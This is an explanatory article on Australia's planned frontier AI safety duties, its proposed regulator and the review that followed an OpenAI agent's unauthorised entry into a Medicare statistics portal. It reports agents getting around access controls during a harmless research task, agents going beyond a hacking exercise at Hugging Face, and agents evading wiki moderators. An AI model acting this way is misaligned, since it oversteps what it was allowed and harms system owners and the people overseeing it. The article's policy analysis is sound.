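# Australia's November 2026 plan for mandatory AI safety standards and an AI safety regulator

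## What did Australia announce on 10 November 2026?

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety and security standards for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and create a regulator to enforce them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the announcement to reporters at Parliament House in Canberra. Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister and Defence Minister, also spoke to reporters. According to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report in The New Indian Express, the standards would apply to every such company that wants to operate in Australia, and those that fall short would face financial penalties.

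Prime Minister Albanese issued two media releases that day, and much of the confusion since has come from treating them as one. *New Australian AI safety and security protections* set out the standards, which consist of six duties, and the plan for a regulator. *Strengthening Australia against AI-driven cyber incidents* covered a review that the government ordered in September, after the American company OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had accessed a government health statistics website without permission in June. The review made 18 recommendations, and Albanese said the government had accepted all of them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

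Albanese argued that nobody can switch AI off, but that the country can still shape it "in Australia's interest". He also called "social licence", the public's willingness to tolerate an industry, "absolutely critical". The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported both remarks and noted that Australia has been promoting itself as a place to build data centres. The government presented the duties as a way to build trust and so attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

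### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The Protective Security Policy Framework is the government's security rulebook for its own agencies. Its *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* similarly defines frontier AI as "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available". The November announcement used "frontier AI company" to mean a developer of such models. That definition is adequate for a press conference, but the bill will need one that settles whether a model six months behind the leaders still counts.

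An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, whereas a plain chatbot just writes an answer. For example, an agent finding out what a country spends on a medicine may run a search, open a website, hit an error and try another way in, without needing a person to approve each step. OpenAI's agent was doing roughly this kind of research into public spending on medicines on 18 June 2026 when it got around a website's blocks and reached files that were not public.

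Misaligned behaviour is conduct by an AI system that its developer or user did not intend or authorise, such as an agent breaking into a website while trying to answer a harmless question. If a criminal tells a model to break into the website, that is misuse instead. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI described the June incident as unintentional, which would make it misaligned behaviour.

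Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme and covers the whole population (the American programme of the same name mainly serves people over 65). Services Australia, a federal agency, delivers it along with other government payments. The agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on Medicare spending and use. Calling this a hacked "Medicare database" can mislead, because the phrase suggests patient records. Albanese said the agent obtained no personal details, and Marles said the data consisted of aggregated figures which have since become public.

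### The six duties

The government proposes that each frontier AI company should have to:

1. Keep security controls in place through every stage of a model's development and deployment. The word "development" matters here. The Straits Times describes the model in the June incident as a prototype that got past its safeguards during training, so a rule that began only when a product went on sale would have missed the case that prompted it.

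2. Identify and manage the serious risks that its models pose. Reports of the announcement do not list the risks that would count as serious.

3. Notify the government rapidly when an incident happens. OpenAI took about three months to report the June breach, and sent the news to a general inbox that staff checked once a day.

4. Allow independent evaluation, meaning that people outside the company test its models or its safeguards. Marles pressed this point with reporters, and tied it to a need for "greater risk management of AI capabilities".

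5. Publish a safety and security framework and keep it up to date. Such a document explains how the company governs itself, how it handles risk and what it tells the public. Several large developers already publish something like it by choice, and a company can rewrite or drop a voluntary document whenever it likes.

6. Keep up with the standards as the government revises them to follow the technology. A fixed list of tests would age badly in this field. A standard that moves also makes it harder for a company to know what it will owe in two years' time, and how the revising would work is still open.

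Companies handle security controls and risk management internally. Notification, evaluation and publication are meant to let outsiders find out whether a company has done that work. The Australian government currently depends heavily on what a developer chooses to reveal. For example, officials learned of the June incident because OpenAI told them.

The third duty is also the least clear of the six. The Associated Press gives "misaligned behavior" as an example of what a company would have to report, while *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026), a legal trade report, refers to cybersecurity incidents instead. Misaligned behavior includes a model lying to its own developer during a test, even if no one else's computer is affected, whereas cybersecurity incidents include a thief copying a company's model files, even though the model does nothing.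 Both readings would cover the June breach, but which other cases a company must report will depend on how the duty is drafted.

A "targeted" regulator would enforce all six duties. It could impose significant penalties and would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. EconoTimes found that the government had not specified penalty amounts or published an estimate of compliance costs.

### The bodies involved

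The regulator would join several bodies that already exist and that are easy to mix up with it.

The Office of AI, which is designing the rules, began work inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 15 July 2026 (White & Case, *Australian AI Update*). It also brings together AI work from across the government (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). Its main product will be the AI Standards, a planned body of legislation that Albanese, Industry and Innovation Minister Tim Ayres and assistant technology minister Andrew Charlton announced the same day in *AI in Australia's interests*. Besides safety, the Standards are to cover the energy and water that data centres use, and the government has promised protection for Australian artists and media alongside them. The six duties announced in November are one part of this larger project.

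The Australian AI Safety Institute tests models and gives advice. Ayres and Charlton announced it in November 2025, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, as a body to evaluate new AI capabilities, share information and support "timely actions" on risks. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the national AI plan, adds that the Institute will advise existing regulators as they hold AI companies to Australian law. The Institute has no enforcement powers of its own. If it found a dangerous flaw in a model today, it could tell the company, ministers and other agencies, but it could not fine anyone. The proposed regulator is meant to fill that gap.

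The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the federal intelligence and cyber security agency, helped to investigate the portal incident. In the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), ASD and its counterparts in Australia's intelligence partnership with Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States had already warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation. The statement is dated 22 June, four days after OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, but the Australian government did not learn of the entry until September.

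The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the review, and these three bodies took part, along with Services Australia and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Officials were therefore examining, among other things, arrangements they were responsible for.

### What is law and what is not

None of the six duties is legally binding yet, because a prime minister's announcement has no legal force of its own. For the duties to take effect, the government must introduce a bill, the House of Representatives and the Senate must pass it, the Governor-General must give assent, and the new Act must commence. As of 10 November, the government had not introduced a bill or published a draft.

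In a July speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese said legislation for the AI Standards should reach Parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. In November, the government set no date for the safety duties and promised more work and consultation before giving further detail. Because the duties are to go into the AI Standards legislation, early 2027 is the best available estimate for them too. That is only the target for introducing a bill, so companies would have to comply some time later.

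One round of consultation began in September, when the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published *Getting it right* (2026) to seek views on AI training and large data centres in Australia. Most of the interest was in electricity and water, but International Business Times noted in *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) that the paper also covers the safety of frontier models. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, specifies that it covers data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier AI. The November plan goes further, with duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. These would cover a company that trains its models in California and only sells access to Australians, which conditions on training in Australia would barely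 affect.

Several reports got the legal position wrong. On 21 November, Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, used the headline "Australia Legislates Six AI Safety Obligations for Frontier Developers", although the article gives early 2027 as the expected date for the legislation. An article by So stated that the government "has established" the regulator. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described "announced plans" and "proposed measures" accurately enough, but the headline suggests a finished scheme. The news agencies were more careful. The Associated Press wrote that Australia "plans to create" a regulator, and Xinhua wrote that the regulator would be established under legislation.

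The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but this does not commit it to every measure they mention. The third recommendation, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so the government could accept it and still decide against such reporting. Likewise, the review asks the government only to examine options for a failure-to-prevent offence, under which a company would commit a crime if it did not take reasonable steps to stop a specified harm. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the published review creates no new duty and sets no reporting rule or start date.

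Incident reporting appears twice in the package. Albanese announced rapid notification as one of the six duties, while the review recommends only that the government consider mandatory reporting, though of a potentially very broad range of incidents, "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Some form of compulsory reporting now looks like settled policy, but how broad it will be still looks undecided.

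Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan inquiry set up in August, gave its own advice before and after the announcement. In October it wrote to Albanese recommending that independent experts work inside the leading AI companies and report on safety, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). By 24 November it had delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations. One of them would place conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* notes that the report refers to the regulator as a proposal the Prime Minister had already announced, and that none of the committee's recommendations is law.

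A separate AI-related rule, easily mistaken for part of the plan, starts on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect individuals. Parliament passed this requirement in 2024, and its start date is unrelated to the incident involving OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal. It affects a bank or an insurer that automates its decisions far more than the developer of a frontier model.

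The table shows where the package stood on 5 December 2026.

| Status | What belongs here | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The six duties for frontier AI companies; a regulator with power to impose penalties | None until Parliament passes an Act and it commences |
| To be considered | The review's broader reporting scheme; changes to criminal law, including a possible failure-to-prevent offence | None, and the government may decide against them |
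| In force | No part of the package; the Office of AI and the Australian AI Safety Institute already exist | No new duties; existing criminal and privacy law still applies |

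## How did an OpenAI agent get into a Medicare portal, and why did the government learn of it so late?

In June 2026 OpenAI asked one of its models how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI trains and tests its models on many questions like this to make them better at finding and interpreting public information. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of a statement in which OpenAI explained that its models are supposed to answer from published statistics. This model was experimental and not intended for release, and it ran without the full set of safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public products.

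The agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency that compiles health statistics, and failed. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a reconstruction from government documents, puts this between about 4am and 5am on Friday 19 June, eastern Australian time. Albanese and most news reports give the date as 18 June, which can also be right because it was still the morning of 18 June in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

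Albanese described the entry in general terms at the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) in New York on 24 September. He said the agent was repeatedly blocked and tried other ways until one worked. In his words, it "didn't accept no for an answer, if you like". Once inside, it went through the service's technical information and source code. According to OpenAI, it was still looking for the figure on skin medicines.

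The agent was researching a routine policy question when it broke into the portal, which nobody had asked it to do. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the review that followed describe "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later called the break-in "not super-sophisticated", which reflects badly on the portal as well as on the model.

### What the agent reached

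OpenAI has given two accounts of what its model reached, and they differ on whether it obtained credentials, the passwords and keys by which a computer system recognises its users. On 10 September, its security team wrote to Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". The team also reported no deleted data and no lasting access, but said the model had created one small test file on the server. In its public statement of 29 September, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. It still maintained that the model had not accessed individual patient records.

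That change matters because stolen credentials can give access to other systems. Albanese had said on 24 September that the evidence then available pointed to no broader compromise of the Services Australia network. This is some reassurance, but he said it five days before OpenAI published its revised account.

The government's own statements come from Services Australia and from a forensic investigation that ASD assisted. Albanese said in September that the agent had accessed public and non-public files and had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still looking into. He believed "at this stage" that it had taken no personal information. The Associated Press reported on 10 November that the information taken had since become public. This presumably referred to the statistics, since no agency would publish its own credentials.

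In the American report *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, Smalley and Greig (2026) described the portal as "containing private information", while Prime Minister Albanese called its contents non-sensitive. His description fits a statistics site better. But officials have reported only that investigators found no evidence that personal records were accessed, and Services Australia had missed the intrusion when it happened. OpenAI had records of the agent's run and so could probably better determine what the agent took, but it also had the most to lose if the findings were damaging.

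Other government systems came into the story on the day of the disclosure. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported three of them as "potentially compromised". OpenAI named three other bodies in its statement, and the cases are quite unlike one another:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool, and the system returned configuration details and operational logs as well as the data. OpenAI said that the model had not accessed individuals' crime records.
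- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved aggregate survey statistics and details of how a reporting system was set up. OpenAI thought it unclear how much of this outsiders were supposed to be able to see.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public anyway. OpenAI acknowledged separate attempts to get past access controls, all of them unsuccessful.

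Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI did not think the last of these met its own criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That is true of the downloads, but it is hard to see how it could be true of the failed attempts. Those look like a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

The list of government websites involved has also grown. On 6 October, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) put the number at "at least five" federal and state websites, including the Medicare portal. Four days later, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentioned a notice from OpenAI about a sixth.

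### Ninety-seven days

Most public information about the delay comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Government Services, tabled them in Parliament on 23 November after a request from Senator Fatima Payman of Western Australia. The table combines dates that Information Age took from these messages with a few from Albanese's briefing and press reports.

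| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has an internal record of the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia staff first look at the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells ASD | 88 |
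| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

For up to 54 of those days, nobody seems to have known. Services Australia had not noticed the breach, and OpenAI began reviewing old training and evaluation runs only after its agents broke into another organisation, Hugging Face, in July. The review covered "billions" of runs. Without the July break-in, OpenAI might well have missed the June one, and Kwon accepted in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

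OpenAI then knew about the break-in for 29 days before the Australian government did. This part of the delay is the hardest to excuse, and a legal reporting deadline would have shortened it. OpenAI also had senior contacts in Canberra, which it could have used instead of reporting the break-in through a public inbox in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reports that Deputy Prime Minister Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the matter. This does not prove that Altman knew about it.

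The email arrived at 2.42am on Thursday 10 September. Services Australia staff checked the inbox once a day and did not read the email until 2.12pm on Friday, almost 36 hours after it came in. On Monday the cyber security team began checking whether the weakness was real, and its head, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". Analysts worked on it overnight. On Tuesday 15 September, five days after the email arrived, the team confirmed the weakness and the agency told ASD.

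The news spread more slowly to senior levels of government than between agencies. Albanese said Gallagher heard towards the end of that week. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and even the Australian AI Safety Institute did not know until nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered in its email to brief Services Australia and supply evidence, but the agency took 12 days to get in touch.

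The wording of OpenAI's email and the address it went to probably contributed a lot to the delay. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and wrote to the address where members of the public report such problems. Services Australia then seems to have treated the email as a tip-off, checking that the vulnerability existed and starting to fix it. But the email also disclosed something much more serious, that an AI model had already exploited the vulnerability. The agency's early internal messages, as reported by Information Age, are about the vulnerability. A phone call from OpenAI to ASD would have been harder to mistake for a routine vulnerability report.

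At the September briefing, a reporter asked Albanese how long the government had taken to get the email out of the mailbox. He continued his account to 15 September without answering, but the tabled documents show that it took a day and a half. They also show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. The government had the email for 14 days before the public heard, about half the 29 days that OpenAI had held its own record of the incident. The government spent some of its 14 days establishing facts, as Albanese said at the time, and investigators did need to do that. It is less clear why they did not call OpenAI until the twelfth day.

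### OpenAI's explanation

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, US time, OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the aftermath. It said it had delayed because it wanted to finish investigating and give Australian agencies a full account, but now thought it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner".

The explanation is plausible, since companies that have suffered or caused a breach often want to understand it before they talk. But if the delay was meant to improve accuracy, it did not help much. After four weeks of waiting for a full account, OpenAI sent five paragraphs, which differed on credentials from what the company told the public 19 days later.

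The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reported that OpenAI would fund improvements to cyber defences and set up a local response task force. The company said it had also expanded its monitoring and cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, so that models there would read stored copies of web pages. It said its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. Cutting off live access is the easier change to believe in, because an agent reading a stored copy of a government website cannot reach the government's server, provided the block holds.

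Kwon flew from the United States to appear before Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney on 6 October. Altman did not appear, an absence Pearlman (2026) noted in the headline of *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) described Kwon's evidence as a concession that OpenAI had botched its handling of the incident.

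Kwon gave the committee the same reason for the delay as the September post, but drew a firmer lesson from it. He said OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information", and that it should use the right channels so that several parts of a government hear at once. He said the company would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents. He also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites, because other people might deliberately use agents to do what OpenAI's had done by accident.

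The two apologies differ slightly in wording. In September OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed the websites in ways they were "not authorised to". Kwon's opening statement, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, used "not directed to" instead. Perhaps nobody meant anything by the change, but whether the access was unauthorised is a legal question as well as a moral one, and as of 10 November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

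### Little harm to privacy, and still serious

A reporter in New York asked Albanese how many of Australia's 27 million people the breach had affected. He answered that there was no evidence it had affected anyone, but he called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said he had told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern".

Asked whether he objected to OpenAI's delay in notifying the government or to the way it did so, Albanese said "It was both." He also called the incident "a clear illustration" of why Australia needed standards for AI, and insisted that "humans must remain in control".

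The timing of the announcement can seem convenient for Albanese, who had been arguing for AI standards since July and had spoken about AI at the United Nations that same week. When a reporter suggested that the breach might help his case, he replied that the timing was a matter of "ascertaining the facts". The documents partly support his explanation, since ASD and Services Australia were still working out what had happened.

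His judgement holds up whatever his motives were. The damage was small mainly because the server held statistics. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia stopped the agent or knew about it at the time. If an agent had looked for its spending figure on a system with a similar weakness that held patient files, it could have exposed many people's records. The incident is still worrying because it showed that a model with a harmless task and no instruction to attack anything would get around a government's access controls, and that it could take months for anyone to notice.

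### Other agents, other systems

The Straits Times called the Medicare breach the first known instance of an AI agent hacking a government website. Given how this one came to light, there may have been earlier cases that nobody knows about. The breach was also one of several incidents in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI or its competitor Anthropic acted on other people's systems.

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had carried out an entire intrusion and reached a limited set of internal datasets, according to HCAMag's *OpenAI discloses more victims in rogue agent cyber incident*. OpenAI took five days to confirm its part. It later found that its agents had also used public web services, such as sites for pasting code or taking screenshots. It said it had seen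 no compromise of those platforms or of accounts on them, and would notify the owners directly.

The Hugging Face intrusion differs from the Medicare case in two ways. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said OpenAI had been testing the maximum cyber capability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. Those agents had been given a hacking exercise and went outside its bounds, whereas the agent in the Medicare portal had been given a question about skin medicines. Hugging Face also detected the intrusion itself, so the public heard from the company before it heard from OpenAI, but Services Australia learned of its intrusion only when it was told. When ASD published its notice, nobody in the Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had entered a federal government website 35 days earlier.

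Some of the other episodes were minor. Smalley and Greig report that over the same months, OpenAI's agents tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, and copied already public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, without authorisation from their trainers.

In a stranger case, OpenAI agents ran their own message board on a German wiki. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup page, Fortune (2026) reported, citing outside researchers. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as evidence that OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. The evidence is circumstantial, but if the researchers are right, the Medicare portal was one of at least two cases in 2026 in which OpenAI learned of its agents'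 misconduct on someone else's website and did not promptly disclose it.

Anthropic also revealed in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three entities, which it has not named. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee in October that Anthropic had not found any unauthorised interaction with Australian government systems, "and we have looked". Australians have to take that largely on trust because it rests on Anthropic's search of its own records, just as the discovery of the Medicare breach rested on OpenAI's search of its records.

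By the time of the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving misaligned agents. It was still searching roughly 50 petabytes (50,000 terabytes) of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. The search was running on about 7,000 dedicated processors, with help from OpenAI's own AI models.

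## What did the review recommend, for companies and for the government itself?

PM&C published the terms of reference for the "Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident" on 24 September, the day Albanese told the public about the Medicare breach. The government released the review's 18 recommendations 47 days later, on 10 November. Government officials were to examine how the government had prepared for and responded to the breach, and to judge whether its laws, governance and information sharing were fit for another such incident.

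They had five subjects to make recommendations on:

1. What people have to report about AI-driven cyber incidents, above what threshold, to whom and through which system. This covers weaknesses in software that an AI has found, as well as break-ins.
2. How federal agencies share information about such incidents, who is responsible for what, and how news reaches senior people.
3. What AI companies have to tell the government, and how they should cooperate while an incident is going on.
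4. Whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties are enough to deter AI-driven incidents.
5. How to make the networks and systems of departments and agencies harder to attack.

The second and fifth subjects are about the government's own conduct, so the government never officially treated the breach as OpenAI's problem alone. PM&C also wanted the review to inform the AI Standards and Australia's work on common international standards for reporting AI safety incidents.

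The terms did not name the Office of AI as one of PM&C's partners, but the government's list included it by November, according to Bot Mutiny. The Office is designing the AI Standards, so some of the people preparing the law also contributed to the recommendations for it, which should save time. Neither list includes anyone from outside the government.

### What the public can read

Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, notes that the government published the recommendations but not the findings behind them or the report. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) could give a different impression, because it opens by saying that the Prime Minister had "unveiled findings".

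Albanese suggested that the government held the report back for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That is plausible for any part that describes weaknesses in systems still running, because publishing it would help anyone who wanted to deliberately point an agent at them. It seems less plausible for the rest. The messages that Gallagher tabled two weeks later show who told whom and when, so the government evidently does not consider the timeline secret. It could publish the reviewers' conclusions about the timeline and black out the technical parts.

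The missing findings make the recommendations harder to use. For example, the reviewers proposed that fewer government systems be reachable from the internet, but readers cannot tell whether the review found a handful of forgotten servers or thousands. Readers will therefore struggle to judge next year whether agencies have done enough.

### What it means to accept a recommendation

In their media release, Albanese and three other ministers wrote that the government "accepts the recommendations and has commenced work to implement them". This is a political promise that nobody can enforce in court, and how much the government has committed to do depends on the verb in each recommendation.

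Recommendation 3, to "consider" mandatory and time-bound reporting, is the best example. The government could carry it out in full by comparing a 24-hour deadline with a 72-hour one and then deciding that voluntary reporting is enough. But that decision would break the promise in its other release of the same day, which lists rapid notification among the duties that companies will have to meet.

Some press coverage has confused the government's promise to impose six mandatory duties with its promise to consider mandatory incident reporting. Bot Mutiny's headline said that Australia would "Require AI Incident Reporting", although the article quotes the word "consider". EconoTimes got the wording right on the day, but ten days later its *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) referred to "recommendations for mandatory reporting". By Bot Mutiny's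 account, The Guardian reported that the government would only consider the six duties as well. That seems too cautious, since Reuters reported that the mandatory protections will form part of next year's bill, but caution is reasonable about the details, which could all change in consultation.

Press reports describe twelve proposals from the review and give numbers for three of them. Some of the twelve may be parts of a single recommendation. The table lists what the government would have to do to keep its promise on each proposal.

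| Subject | Proposal | What acceptance promises |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Recommendation 3: consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting | A decision, which could be no |
| Reporting | Recommendation 4: explore options to support timely reporting of incidents and near misses | A look at the options |
| Criminal law | Recommendation 8: the Attorney-General's Department to consider options for reform | Advice to ministers |
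| AI companies | Encourage frontier AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia | Encouragement |
| Testing | The Australian AI Safety Institute to consider what capacity it needs | An assessment by the Institute, not necessarily money |
| Wider policy | Deeper involvement in international AI initiatives | More activity, of a kind still to be settled |
| Wider policy | More transparency | The same |
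| Wider policy | More research and development to support safer adoption of AI | The same |
| Government systems | AI training for agency staff | Training |
| Government systems | Stronger baseline cyber defences | Improvement, though press reports mention no target |
| Government systems | Fewer systems reachable from the internet | A reduction, again with no reported target |
| Crisis plans | Responsible agencies to consider how AI affects the hazards in their plans | Findings and proposed changes by the end of 2026 |

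The proposals for government systems are more definite than those for companies, because they require agencies to act, for example by strengthening their defences. The reviewers had good reason to be more tentative about companies. A new reporting scheme or a new crime needs an Act of Parliament, whereas ministers can tell their own departments to train staff or switch off a server. EconoTimes reported that, as of 20 November, officials were still working out how to implement the recommendations and whether to pursue changes to the law.

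### Companies, crime and testing

Recommendations 3, 4 and 8 would affect companies most. Under recommendation 4, the government might encourage companies to come forward by limiting how it can use what they disclose, as it already does for some cyber incidents. Under recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department will consult the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and other agencies about options that include a failure-to-prevent offence and criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation.

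The reviewers had to consider whether existing offences were adequate. They passed the hardest part of that question to the Attorney-General's Department, which the government had not listed as taking part in the review. That may be why the wording is so open, with the options joined by "and/or".

The recommendation about the Australian AI Safety Institute is awkwardly timed. Officials said on 10 November that the Institute would carry out the independent safety assessments of AI models, Information Age reported. On the same day, the government accepted a recommendation that the Institute consider what capacity it needs for technical research and evaluation. The government therefore assigned the work before anyone had worked out how many people it would take. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and publishes Information Age, asked, "Where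 are those people in the plan?" The society has an interest because its members might be hired, but the government should still be able to answer the question.

A recommendation about attracting AI companies is odd in a review of a break-in, but there is a safety case for it. Officials would find it easier to reach a company with a safety team in Sydney than one that writes to a public inbox from California, and probably easier to make it comply with Australian law. The economic case is that Albanese wants AI investment. These two aims would conflict if the new regulator had to penalise a company that ministers had just persuaded to come.

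The proposal on international work has the clearest use of the wider policy proposals. Without common standards, a company that has to notify organisations around the world, as OpenAI did, may find that each country defines an incident differently and sets its own deadline and form. The company can then spend the first days working out what it has to tell each organisation. EconoTimes does not specify whose transparency the reviewers wanted to increase. If they meant the government's as well as the companies', ministers could start by being more open about the review.

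### Old systems and exposed ones

The government started dealing with its old technology without waiting for the review. In late September, officials announced that it had ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reported that the government would also retire vulnerable systems sooner.

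Old systems are risky mainly because suppliers eventually stop issuing fixes, so a newly discovered weakness may stay open for as long as the system runs. Agencies can now rely less on attackers ignoring an obscure server with nothing valuable on it, because AI agents can try one site after another with little effort. OpenAI's agent failed at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and then moved on to the Medicare portal.

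After the stocktake, an agency still has to replace or disconnect each system on the list, and people may depend on services that run on it. Without money for replacements, an agency can easily end up running systems it knows are dangerous.

Advice under the Protective Security Policy Framework supports the same conclusion as the stocktake. It warns that frontier AI makes known vulnerabilities, old systems and poor security habits more dangerous, and calls the result a "vulnerability storm". iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports concern that AI is cutting the time an attack takes from days to hours, and says the government wants agencies to respond by fixing basics they have long neglected. That means following ASD's guidance, including the Essential Eight, a set of protective measures such as installing software updates promptly and keeping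 backups.

EconoTimes reported that the review proposed stronger baseline defences and fewer exposed systems. Agencies already had this advice. The review adds a public commitment by ministers and some urgency.

Reducing exposure is probably the more useful of the two against agents, because an agent on the internet cannot directly attack a server it cannot reach. But the Medicare portal has to be online because its purpose is to give the public statistics. The source code, internal files and credentials that the agent reached did not have to be accessible through the same website. The remedy for a service like this is to separate what the public needs from everything else, which takes more work than disconnecting an unused server.

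It is less clear whether stronger baseline defences would have stopped the agent. Kwon's remark that the break-in was "not super-sophisticated" suggests they might have. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether Services Australia had missed an update, set something up badly or made some other mistake.

The review also recommended AI training for staff. Someone at Services Australia who knew what an AI agent was, and why it mattered that one had got into a website without being asked to, might not have handled OpenAI's email as an ordinary tip.

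ASD's cyber security centre, the ACSC, also advises organisations outside the government. Its alert *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* offers ways to reduce the danger from misaligned AI, along with guidance on using AI securely. ASD sensibly treats misalignment as something ordinary organisations have to defend against, since a website owner has no say in how a company in California trains its models. However, the alert is not binding, and smaller organisations are less likely to have someone who reads alerts.

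### Using AI to find the holes first

The Department of Home Affairs and its minister do not quite agree about how much AI the government itself needs. The department advised agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". On 10 November the minister, Tony Burke, said Australia had to be able to "use the technology to find vulnerabilities before others do".

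The two positions are compatible. Most agencies would gain more from installing updates than from buying an expensive AI model, because the model would mostly find weaknesses that existing updates already fix. But updates help only once somebody has found a weakness and written a fix, so even an agency that installs every update promptly can have undiscovered flaws. This happened in October, when, according to Information Age, several government websites had to go offline for urgent repairs after security researchers overseas used AI to find flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

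So it makes sense for ASD, or some other central body, to search government systems with the best models while other agencies handle the basics. The PHP case also helps explain why the terms of reference covered weaknesses that AI finds. A researcher whose model finds a serious flaw in software that much of the government uses needs to know who to tell, and the government needs to hear about it before attackers do.

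### Crisis plans and escalation

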